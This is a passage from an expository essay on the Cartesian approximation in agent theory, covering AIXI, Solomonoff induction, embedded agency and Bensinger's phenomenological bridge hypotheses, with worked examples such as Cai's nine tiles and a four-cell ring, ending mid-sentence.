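# The Cartesian approximation: treating an agent as separate from the universe that contains it

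## The formal agent and what separating it from the world assumes

The Cartesian approximation is a modelling choice in the theory of rational agents that treats the agent as a system outside its environment. The two affect each other only through a fixed set of signals: the agent sends actions, and the environment sends back percepts. Decision theory, reinforcement learning and the theory of universal artificial intelligence all rely on this model, usually without comment. But a real agent, such as a person, a dog or a computer, is a physical part of the world it reasons about, made of the same material as everything around it and far smaller than the whole. Theorists call such agents *embedded*. They have a well-developed mathematics for separated agents but only fragments of one for embedded agents. They therefore apply the mathematics of separated agents to embedded ones, and it is still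 an open question how much error this introduces.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game, and he can treat himself as an atom that never changes.

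Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so she has no separate function to feed inputs into. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and she will take only one, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the actions she won't take. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an exact model of even one way it might be. She is also made of the same parts as her surroundings, so she can change herself, perhaps for the worse.

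For Alexei there is a theory that fits on one line. Reading the line takes some definitions.

### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment, which returns a percept $e_t$. When the model includes rewards, the percept is a pair $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$, where $o_t$ is an observation, such as a screenful of pixels, and $r_t$ is a reward, a number that the agent tries to make large. The history $h_{<t}=a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$.

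A policy $\pi$ is a function that gives, for every history, the next action or a probability for each possible next action. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines the agent as its policy. Unlike a physical agent, an agent defined this way has no temperature or location, takes no time to choose an action, and cannot break.

An environment $\nu$ gives the probabilities of percepts for every sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write this as

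$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

the probability that the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ come out when the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ go in. The double bar marks a difference from ordinary conditional probability. An ordinary $P(e\mid a)$ comes from a joint distribution over actions and percepts, which includes how likely the action was to begin with, and there an action can be evidence about whatever caused it. People who carry umbrellas see more rain than people who do not, though handing someone an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Behind the double bar, the actions arrive from outside, like the umbrella one hands over.

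Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the agent presses a switch and 0.3 if it does not. These two probabilities fully specify the environment, which assigns no probability to the agent pressing the switch. Martin and colleagues write the environment $\nu$ with a single conditioning bar and admit that this abuses the notation, since $\nu$ is not a distribution over actions.

One rule restricts $\nu$: a percept may not depend on later actions. In symbols,

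$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})\quad\text{for every } a_{t+1}.$$

The next action $a_{t+1}$ does not occur on the left, so the total on the right has to come out the same whichever action the agent takes next. Pressing the switch tomorrow cannot change the chance that the lamp was on today. Environments that obey the rule are *chronological*. (Wyeth and Hutter have ≥ where the equation above has =, which leaves some probability for the percepts to stop arriving altogether.)

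A policy and an environment together give every history a probability:

$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{1:m})=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\;\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

The expected total reward under these probabilities is the value of the policy in that environment, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$. Each factor in the product comes from either the policy or the environment, so a theorist can replace the policy without changing $\nu$.

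### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Alexei still does not know which game he is playing. Ray Solomonoff worked out an answer in the 1960s for the simpler case of a predictor that only watches. His prior gives a string of symbols $x$ the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $p$ is a program and $|p|$ is its length in bits. In the terms of *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), $M(x)$ is the chance that $U$ produces a string starting with $x$ when its input is random bits. Coin flips spell out a given ten-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$ and a given twenty-bit program with probability $2^{-20}$, so the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

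The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is $M(x1)$ divided by $M(x)$. Both sums exclude programs whose output has disagreed with the data. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to Epicurus, who would keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who would prefer the simplest.

The method comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. Up to a constant factor, $M$ is also a weighted sum of all the probability rules that a program can approximate from below, where a rule $\mu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and $K(\mu)$ is the length of its shortest description. A sum of non-negative terms is never smaller than any one of them. So if $\mu$ is the rule that really generates the data, $M(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, or, after taking logarithms,

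$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu),$$

give or take a constant that depends on the choice of $U$. On the left is the predictor's total surprise at the data, in bits. The first term on the right is the surprise of someone who knew the true rule all along. If that rule takes 500 bits to describe, then ignorance of it costs about 500 bits at most, however long the data run. The proof needs $\mu$ to be one of the terms in the sum. For a process that is not, no bound follows.

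AIXI is the extension of this to an agent that acts. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and Demski and Garrabrant give it in its one-line form:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment. The computer $U$ runs $q$ on the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and the last sum adds up the weights of the programs that return exactly the listed observations and rewards. Each program's weight depends on its length $\ell(q)$. The steps before $k$ have already happened, so a program that doesn't reproduce their observations and rewards contributes nothing, which has the same effect as Bayesian updating.

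The bracket contains the total reward from the current step $k$ to the final step $m$. The sums and maxima to its left alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might send at a step, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts received by then. The $\arg\max$ on the far left returns the action that leads to the highest expected total.

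The actions occur in this formula only as input to $U$, so every program $q$ explains the percepts but not the actions.

Martin and colleagues describe AIXI alongside two related agents, AIμ and AIξ. AIμ knows the true environment $\mu$ from the start and maximises value in it. AIξ does not know $\mu$, so it maximises value under a weighted mixture $\xi$ of candidate environments. AIXI is the version of AIξ whose candidates are all the environments that a program can approximate from below, with each environment $\nu$ weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

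For example, the formula can be applied to an agent that faces two levers and has two pulls. Only two programs fit its history so far. One is two bits shorter than the other, so its weight is four times as large. Normalized to sum to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The programs predict the same results for the left lever but different results for the right one.

| | Shorter program (weight 0.8) | Longer program (weight 0.2) |
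|---|---|---|
| Left lever pays | 5 | 5 |
| Right lever pays | 0 | 20 |

With a single pull left, the agent would choose the left lever, since 5 is more than the right lever's expected payout of $0.2\times 20=4$. With two pulls left, it would start on the right. If it starts on the left, it collects 5 and learns nothing, because both programs predicted 5. It then pulls left again, for a total of 10. If it starts on the right, then with probability 0.8 the payout is 0, which rules out the longer program, and the agent switches to the left lever for a total of 5. With probability 0.2 the payout is 20, and it pulls right again for a total of 40. The expected total from starting on the right is $0.8\times5+0.2\times40=12$.

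So the agent pulls the right lever first, although the left one pays more on that pull. It does this without an added bonus for curiosity. The gain comes from choosing the second pull after seeing the first payout. An agent that had to commit to both pulls in advance could do no better than pulling left twice, for a total of 10.

Pulling a lever never changes the weights, because neither program models who pulls levers or why. The weights stay at four to one until a payout arrives.

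### What "Cartesian" means

René Descartes held that mind and body act on each other and that each could exist without the other. Agent theorists adopted the structure of this doctrine without its metaphysics. *Cartesian agent*, an entry on the alignment theory reference site Arbital, defines the term as an agent that is a separate system from its environment, with only sensory information and motor outputs crossing the boundary between them. The usual formal version has two Turing machines, each reading what the other writes.

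The model separates the agent from its environment, but using it does not commit anyone to a position on souls or consciousness. A thermostat can have a Cartesian description, and a materialist can work with AIXI without contradiction. According to Wyeth and Hutter, AIXI is dualist in the sense that its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it.

The word "embedded" has changed meaning in this field. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI itself as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment", meaning only that the two interact. Critics of AIXI called this arrangement "Cartesian"; the forum post *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier through which only sensory bits and action bits can pass. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked, called the alternative "naturalized" agency, after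 the philosophical project of naturalizing epistemology. They switched to "embedded" because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant. An embedded agent need not be embodied, since a program with no robot body still runs on hardware somewhere.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic", meaning Cartesian in this sense. By 2025 Hutter had adopted the critics' term, and he and Wyeth open their paper by calling AIXI a Cartesian dualist. "Embedded" has also acquired a stricter computational meaning. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), the environment is a computation that also simulates the agent. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses "Cartesian" differently, treating the division into agent and environment as one way of dividing up the world, without claiming that the world itself contains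 that division.

### Four assumptions

To use the loop for a physical agent, a theorist has to suppose four things. The grouping is this text's own.

- The bridge is fixed. Some rule links physical events to the symbols in the history, so that this pattern of light on a sensor is that percept, and the rule never changes.
- Actions are free. The agent can send any action after any history, and its choice carries no information about the environment apart from what the action brings about.
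- There are no side channels. Agent and world affect each other through the listed percepts and actions and in no other way, which excludes waste heat, damage, and anyone reading the agent's memory.
- The hypotheses are large enough. The agent's true environment is among those to which it gives positive weight, which makes the learning problem *realizable*.

The lever example satisfies all four assumptions by construction. A payout of 20 always registers as 20, nobody rigged the levers after predicting which one the agent would pull, neither lever can electrocute the agent, and one of the two programs is true.

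Demski and Garrabrant instead divide the subject by features of the agent. They describe an embedded agent as one that lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the environment. They warn that these features are entangled, so the features match the four assumptions only loosely.

An agent smaller than the world cannot store an exact model of it, so the true model may be missing from its hypotheses. A large world may also contain copies of the agent. Its actions are then no longer free in the sense above, because it can infer its copies' choices from its own. An agent built from ordinary parts has side channels, and its bridge can shift, for example when somebody rewires a sensor. An agent that reasons about itself may be able to predict its own choice, which makes it hard to say what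 its alternatives are.

Some of the problems in their survey fall outside the four assumptions because they are more about goals than about the interface between agent and world. These problems are how an agent can trust a more capable successor and how it can keep its own subsystems from pursuing other goals.

AIXI's set of hypotheses is enormous, but it leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this point and says that single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes the agent is cleanly separated from its environment and interacts with it through well-defined channels.

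### Why theorists keep the separation

The clearest reason to treat the agent as separate from its environment is that it makes planning simple. The simplest model of choice is $\arg\max$, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. An environment $\nu$ provides such a function for every sequence of actions, including those the agent is certain never to take, so it is well defined what would have happened if Alexei had pressed the other button. Nobody has yet found a function that does this in general for Emmy.

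The definition of optimality also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher in the same environment. This comparison makes sense only if changing the policy leaves the environment unchanged, which it doesn't if the agent is part of the world.

Because the formalism separates the agent from its environment, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) can state exactly what AIXI achieves. No agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter based a numerical measure of intelligence on that average, and AIXI is by definition its upper bound.

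This result is less impressive than it may sound, because AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises a certain average, so no policy can beat it on that average. The important question is whether the average is the right one. Genewein and colleagues grant that one may doubt whether performance over all computable worlds matters for systems that have to work in this one. They also grant that the choice of universal computer may matter in practice, though it changes program lengths only by a constant.

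The learning guarantee is better supported. The proof for Solomonoff's predictor carries over to environments nearly unchanged. For any sequence of actions, $\xi(e\,\|\,a)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(e\,\|\,a)$, again up to a constant. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the corresponding result that $\xi$ converges to the true $\mu$.

The actions can be wise, foolish or random, because the mixture doesn't have to predict them. But the bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. An agent that never pulls a particular lever learns nothing about the reward from pulling it, and theorems about prediction don't guarantee that the agent will try.

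AIXI's inventor and its critics disagree about its main defect. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) says the major drawback is that AIXI is uncomputable. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation for artificial intelligence "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". It argues that any computable substitute for AIXI would be a physical object, and its surroundings could change it in ways that would not show up in its percepts.

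That seems right as far as it goes. AIXI itself cannot run on any machine, so it has no hardware for the world to damage. Treating the agent as separate from the world introduces a measurable error only when there is a machine with sensors and motors, and someone has to specify which of its physical states count as percepts and which as actions.

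## How a physical theory yields percepts and actions

A physical theory consists of a set of possible world states and a law for how those states change, with no reference to an observer. A complete theory of this kind would describe every particle in a laboratory, including those in the instruments and the physicist. It would still give no probability for what the physicist sees next, because none of its terms stands for a percept.

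*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) argues that as cosmological models have grown from one planet to many universes, the observer's place in them has become harder to find. Past a certain size, the models predict nothing for anyone, just as a perfect map doesn't help people who don't know where they are on it. Hutter adds an "observer process" to the objective theory, and considers only the two together a complete theory of everything.

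The gap remains even for someone who knows all the physical facts. *Algorithmic Idealism*, by Markus Müller, includes a dialogue between a doctor and a patient who has paid a company to run a computer simulation of the patient later. The doctor says that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation, and can't see what the patient is still uncertain about. But these facts don't settle what the patient should expect to experience next.

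### The type error

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) describes the gap as a type error. In programming, a type error occurs when an operation receives the wrong kind of data, as when a program tries to add a number to a word. An agent's hypotheses describe the universe in terms of atoms or quantum fields, but its data arrive in the agent's own format, such as patches of red and green. To check a hypothesis against its data, the agent needs a rule for comparing the two.

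Bensinger, who based the post on ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had shared on Facebook, calls such a rule a bridge rule. A *phenomenological bridge hypothesis* is a bridge rule that the agent holds with some probability and can revise. "Phenomenology" here means an agent's models of its own introspected experiences, and a simple program can have a bridge hypothesis without being conscious.

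Renaming things doesn't remove the error. Even if the tiles of an imagined world were cyan and yellow, matching the colours an agent perceives, a hypothesised cyan tile would still be a different thing from a perceived patch of cyan, and the agent would need a rule to connect them.

### Cai and the nine tiles

Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent named Cai, which receives colours in groups of four. They are cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M), and so far Cai has received

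$$\text{CYYM}\quad\text{CYYY}\quad\text{CYCM}\quad\text{CYYY}.$$

Cai has to predict the next group. It starts with the belief that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change in steps by a fixed local law. (Bensinger warns that "belief" is shorthand for Cai weighting its predictions as though it believed this.) The grid is three tiles by three, and each tile is white, black or gray. Only tiles that share an edge affect each other.

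Cai assumes it is the black tile in the centre, so it can sense its four neighbours but has to infer the corners. It also assumes that each group of colours comes from those neighbours in the order south, west, north, east.

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. Its law is complicated. Gray and white tiles that share an edge exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray tile on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, but stays black if it also touches a third white tile.

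Under Hypothesis B, the law is simple. Gray and white tiles that share an edge exchange shades, and nothing else ever changes. The bridge is the same as before, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan.

Both hypotheses fit all four groups. The table gives the grids each hypothesis implies, row by row from the top, with w for white, g for gray and b for black. All tiles change at once, and a gray tile with two white neighbours turns both gray.

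| Step | Colours | Grid under Hypothesis A | Grid under Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | www / wbg / bbb | www / wbg / bbb |
| 2 | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | wwg / wbw / bbb |
| 3 | CYCM | wbw / wbg / bbb | wgw / wbg / bbb |
| 4 | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | gwg / wbw / bbb |
| 5 | not yet seen | wbw / wbg / bbb, so CYCM | wgw / gbg / bbb, so CMCM |

The hypotheses first differ at step 3, when the northern colour turns cyan. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile has turned black, and one step later it turns white again and leaves no trace. Under Hypothesis B, the tile has turned gray and only looks cyan. Gray spreads to neighbouring white tiles, so at step 4 it is in the upper-left corner, where Cai can't see it. At step 5 it reaches the western tile, and Cai should see magenta in the west for the first time.

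From then on, Hypothesis A gives CYYY and CYCM in alternation, and Hypothesis B gives CYYY and CMCM. Cai can't determine from its existing data which to expect, but if either hypothesis is true, the next group will show which one.

To settle such cases, an agent's prior has to penalize complexity in both the physical law and the bridge. Bensinger shows that always choosing the simplest law, or always the simplest bridge, fails. If bridges can be arbitrarily complex, the universe could be a single apricot, each of whose atoms has its own bridge to some elaborate experience. An agent that insists on the simplest possible bridge will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* lists reasonable priors for bridge hypotheses among the open problems.

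### From a law and a bridge to an environment

Cai only watches. An agent that also acts needs a second bridge, which runs from its actions to the world. The full construction has these parts:

- a set of world states $w$, with a probability $P(w_0)$ for each starting state;
- a law $L(v\mid w)$, the probability that state $w$ turns into state $v$ in one step;
- a writing map $G(v,a)$, which takes a state and an action and returns the state with the action's effect put in;
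- a reading map $R(e\mid w)$, the probability of percept $e$ when the world is in state $w$.

At step $k$, the law turns the old state $w_{k-1}$ into $v_k$. The writing map puts in the action, which gives $w_k=G(v_k,a_k)$, and the agent then reads $e_k$ from $w_k$. The agent never sees the states themselves, so the probability of its percepts is a sum over all the ways the world could have gone:

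$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{w_0}P(w_0)\sum_{v_1,\dots,v_t}\;\prod_{k=1}^{t}L(v_k\mid w_{k-1})\,R(e_k\mid w_k).$$

This is the kind of environment AIXI requires, because it takes the actions as given and its percepts don't depend on later actions. The second condition holds because summing over the last percept removes the last reading factor, since the probabilities of the possible readings add up to one. Summing over $v_t$ then removes the last factor of the law, and nothing left in the formula depends on $a_t$.

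Roboticists model the same loop with slightly different parts. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) uses a sensor channel from world states to sensor states, which is the reading map. Its world channel combines the law with the writing map, giving the next world state from the current world state and the actuator state. A policy connects the two channels by choosing actuator states based on sensor states.

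They draw the boundary around the brain or controller and count the agent's body as part of the world, because the controller receives only one stream of signals and can't directly detect where the body ends. A walking robot's legs are therefore outside the agent, just as the floor is. They then assume that the controller depends on the world only through the sensor signals and that the world depends on the controller only through the actuator signals.

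Montúfar and colleagues also hold both channels fixed. They acknowledge that an animal's sensors and muscles change as its body develops, but they assume that development has already finished, so that only the policy changes through learning. This assumption of a fixed bridge is probably accurate enough for a robot over an afternoon.

The writing map is easiest to see in a simulator. In *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015), the world state is the simulator's state, which includes the pose and velocity of every object and the forces on it. The action is the value that the controller passes to the physics engine before the next update. A simulator's programmer provides an input variable for that value, but the physical world has no ready-made equivalent, so the theorist must choose a physical quantity to use instead.

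The reading map discards most of the state. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) takes its title from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used *Umwelt* for the aspects of the world that affect an animal and that the animal can affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow have different reading and writing maps, so the same physics yields two different environments.

### A ring of four cells

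A world of four cells in a ring, each holding a 0 or a 1, can illustrate the whole construction. Under its physical law, each value moves to the next cell at every step, and the value in cell 4 moves to cell 1. After the values have moved, the agent writes its action into cell 3 and then reads its percept from cell 2.

The table follows a ring that starts as 1, 0, 0, 1, with an agent that sends the actions 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

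| Step | Value the law brings to cell 3 | Action written there | Cells 1 to 4 afterwards | Percept from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

An action written into cell 3 at step $t$ is in cell 4 at step $t+1$, in cell 1 at step $t+2$ and in cell 2 at step $t+3$, where the agent reads it. No other writing interferes on the way, since the agent writes only to cell 3. So from step 4 on,

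$$e_t=a_{t-3}.$$

The first three percepts come from the starting values of cells 1, 4 and 3, in that order. The starting value of cell 2 never reaches the agent, because that value moves into cell 3 at step 1 and the agent overwrites it.

If each starting value is a fair coin flip, the environment is

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=2^{-\min(t,3)}$$

when every percept from step 4 on equals the action of three steps before, and zero otherwise. The formula has no cells in it. An agent that starts with a Solomonoff-style mixture could learn this environment as "what I send comes back three steps later" and never form the idea of a ring.

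The result depends on details of the bridge that are easy to overlook. If the agent wrote before the values moved rather than after, its actions would come back after two steps. The environment would be different even though the law and the two cells were the same.

The writing also overrides the law, which determines that cell 3 will hold at each step whatever cell 2 held one step earlier. Without the writing, the ring in the table would have put 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 into cell 3 over the five steps. The writing map replaces these values with the actions, since otherwise $\nu$ could not have an entry for every sequence of actions. $\nu$ gives probabilities for what follows each of the 32 possible sequences of five actions, but the law alone allows only one of those sequences from this starting state.

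The only policy that would never contradict the law is to copy the last percept, after a first action that happens to match the starting value of cell 2. Under every other policy, the agent acts on the ring from outside. In a real universe, the agent's computer is part of the state $w$, and the law already determines what it will send to its motors. The construction replaces that output with a freely chosen action, which needs a justification the physics doesn't supply. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) starts from this difficulty. The law of a cellular automaton completely determines what happens in it, which seems to leave no room for anything that acts.

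### Bridges to the agent's own hardware

In Cai's model of the world, Cai is one black tile. A single tile that can only be white, gray or black can't carry out Cai's computations, so the model must be wrong. Either Cai's thinking happens outside the grid, as if Cai were plugged into a simulation, or the grid is more complicated than Cai supposes, perhaps with finer patterns underneath the tiles. To predict its own behaviour, Cai will eventually need a way to link its experiences to whatever physical pattern produces them.

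People have had to find the bridge between physical theory and their own percepts and actions by experiment. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood. Anatomists later examined other people's brain tissue under a microscope, saw a fine mesh of connected cells, and inferred that a similar mesh in their own heads did their thinking. Each step relied on earlier bridges, such as the belief that a microscope makes small things look large.

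A machine might have an easier time. Bensinger imagines an AI that can decode its visual field into binary data and examine its own transistors, each of which has either a positive or a negative voltage. Almost nothing would then remain to be explained except whether a positive voltage corresponds to an introspected 1 or 0. The voltages alone don't determine which, and engineers have built circuits under both conventions.

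Percepts can also come from inside the agent. An agent might sense how much memory it is using, and Bensinger counts this as ordinary evidence about the world, since it shows that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. Similarly, he says that someone who longs to become a parent could in principle infer from this longing alone that their mind evolved. Introspection can be mistaken, as eyesight can, but a reading that correlates with the state of the world is evidence whether the sensor is inside or outside the agent.

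In the construction, all of this belongs to the reading map. The map takes the whole state $w$, which includes the agent's chips, so its output can describe them. The writing map is also a bridge under Bensinger's definition, which allows a bridge hypothesis to link an experienced decision to the behaviour that follows. A bridge hypothesis may also be non-causal, identifying an experience with a physical state or stating only that the two occur together.

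### Axioms or hypotheses

A designer could avoid much of this trouble by building the right bridge into the agent as a fixed rule that the agent cannot doubt. Bensinger calls such a rule a bridge axiom. The environment $\nu$ above has one built in, because the same reading and writing maps apply at every step.

He objects that the designers don't know the right bridge. They are not completely certain how the agent's perceptual states arise from physics, or even that their present physics is the final one. If they programmed the agent never to revise their guess and the guess were wrong, the agent could never find out, and it would have to attribute every resulting error to the outside world.

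Suppose Hypothesis B is true, but Cai's designers have given it the bridge of Hypothesis A as an axiom. At step 5 Cai sees CMCM. Because the bridge is fixed, Cai can't consider that the northern tile was gray at step 3 and only looked black. It has to complicate the law instead, perhaps by adding a rule that a black tile in the north leaves something gray behind in the corner. The amended law might fit its observations for a while. If Cai had assigned some probability to both hypotheses, it would have dropped Hypothesis A.

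Revisable bridges fit into the separated model without difficulty. If the agent gives bridge $b$ the probability $P(b)$, and the law together with that bridge yields the environment $\nu_b$, then its overall prediction is

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_b P(b)\,\nu_b(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

which is again an environment. After each percept, the bridges that predicted it well gain weight. So an agent may be thoroughly uncertain about its bridge and still be Cartesian.

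Bensinger thinks revisable bridges matter most for an agent whose hardware is likely to change a great deal. For such an agent, the sum helps only if it includes bridges that allow for the change. If somebody swapped the wires from Cai's western and eastern sensors overnight, predictions from a hypothesis that allows for swapped wires would recover quickly, but predictions from a sum over bridges all based on the present wiring would not, however many bridges it included. Every term in the sum also returns some percept at every step, so none of them represents the agent's destruction.

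### Could an agent do without a bridge?

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger lists possible problems with bridge hypotheses. A permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses is artificial, and an agent might penalise complexity too heavily on one side of it. A scheme that suits one kind of brain might fail to predict what experience would be like after somebody extended the visual cortex onto new hardware. The whole idea is also somewhat suspicious, because if the world is purely physical and an agent came to understand it completely, its beliefs should presumably just look like the world, with no separate category for sensations.

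He answers that learning from experience requires one process that produces updates and another that receives them. Without hypotheses, Cai would experience colours forever without expecting anything. With hypotheses but no colours, it would have only pictures of the world that never change. With both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and discard them, because nothing would connect a colour to a tile. Perceptions and hypotheses do different things, and an agent that treated them as the same kind of thing would make systematic mistakes about itself.

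An agent can accept that its percepts are physical events and still find it useful to handle them separately. Doing so doesn't make mind and matter different substances. Bensinger compares this to walking on the Earth. There is only one Earth, but that doesn't mean one leg is best for walking on it.

The argument shows that a learner must have a part that takes in data, a part that changes in response, and something that connects them, but not that the connection has to be a hypothesis separate from those about physics. One commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that Cai could write either of its hypotheses as a program that outputs only predicted colours. The program would contain no tiles, so there would be no type error. On this view, the division into a world and a bridge is a convenience for minds that are good at picturing objects in space.

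For prediction, the commenter is right. The ring has a twin in which every cell holds the opposite value and the agent's bridge flips each bit on its way in and out. The physical states and bridges differ, but the two environments are identical, so the agent could not tell them apart by any sequence of actions. AIXI's programs have no labelled bridge either, but another commenter described how one would emerge anyway. A program that predicts an agent's input well would probably compute the state of the universe, then apply a function that finds the agent's machine in that state and returns the bits arriving there. That function would be AIXI's bridge, though AIXI would not represent it separately.

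The division matters when the agent wants something other than percepts. Suppose it wants cell 4 to hold a 1. In the original ring it should send a 1, which moves into cell 4 at the next step, but in the twin it should send a 0. The agent cannot tell from its percepts which ring it is in, and if its hypotheses contained only percepts, it could not represent that goal.

Alex Flint had a different worry, about starting from an inner sensory world with a sharp boundary around it. Any bridge seems to presuppose such a boundary, since a bridge needs two sides. One comment on the first post gives the example of an AI made of gears and pulleys. An observer may find it useful to describe some of the gears as processing information and the rest as machinery, but the gears all obey the same mechanics, and the division seems to belong to the observer's description. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*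 similarly complained that bridges only move the problem one step back, because nothing in a bridge hypothesis marks one end of it as a self.

Bensinger replied to Flint that his main concern was how an agent can reduce its own mental types to physics, a problem that is harder to avoid than an outsider's version of it. That is fair, but Flint's point still applies to the construction of $\nu$, where an outsider draws the line. Nothing about the ring singles out cell 2 as an eye or cell 3 as a hand. Biehl and Polani define perception and action inside an automaton whose law fixes everything, but their definitions apply only after someone has chosen which patterns in space and time count as entities.

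It is less clear how much harm it does to start with the line. A commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), the second post in the series, pointed out that people start life as intuitive dualists and revise this view as they get evidence. Even those who believe in immaterial souls know that a blow to the head can affect their thinking. If an agent can learn that its inner world is physical, it may not matter much that its designers began by treating that world as separate. But the agent can learn this only if its hypotheses can express it.

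Bensinger knew of one framework that might avoid bridges altogether, updateless decision theory (UDT), but wrote that he didn't understand it well enough to judge. A UDT agent doesn't update hypotheses on percepts. As one commenter explained, it has a description of its own program and a prior over programs for the whole world, with nothing in those world programs marked as agent, sensor or transistor. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program maps inputs to outputs in this way, the world turns out like that". In doing so, it may discover that certain events in the world amount to its inputs and outputs, and may find several copies of itself. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* replaces the bridge rule with a mathematical operation that determines which computations the physical universe runs.

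The same commenter noted a drawback of the UDT approach, which is that the agent's goals must be stated in terms of the basic constituents of reality. Someone who wanted the agent to make paperclips would have to define a paperclip in those terms, but people know paperclips only by how they look and feel. The designers would therefore have to work out how physics relates to their own percepts, even though the agent would no longer need to do this for its own.

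## The cost of locating the agent within a physical theory

An agent that treats its bridge as a hypothesis has to assign that bridge a probability before seeing any evidence. Under the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis consists of a physical theory and a bridge, and its weight is 2^(−L), where L is their combined length in bits.

Suppose two hypotheses fit an agent's percepts equally well. The first needs 40 bits for its physics and 10 for its bridge. The second needs 25 bits for its physics and 22 for its bridge. (These are made-up numbers, far too small for any real physics.) The totals are 50 and 47, so the odds for the second hypothesis are

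$$\frac{2^{-47}}{2^{-50}}=2^{3}=8\text{ to }1,$$

although its bridge is more than twice as long. An agent that compared only the physics would put the odds for the second at $2^{15}$, or 32,768 to 1. An agent that compared only the bridges would favour the first by $2^{12}$, or 4,096 to 1. Next to those figures, 8 to 1 is a mild preference. It would take only three percepts to cancel it, if the first hypothesis gave each of them twice the probability that the second did.

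Hutter applies the same accounting to the history of astronomy. He writes $q$ for a program that computes a universe and $s$ for a program that extracts one observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he selects the one with the smallest $\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$. A geocentric model describes the planets almost as an astronomer on Earth records them, so its $s$ is short. A heliocentric model has a simpler $q$, but its $s$ has to convert positions around the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. If both models fitted the astronomical tables of 1600 perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if

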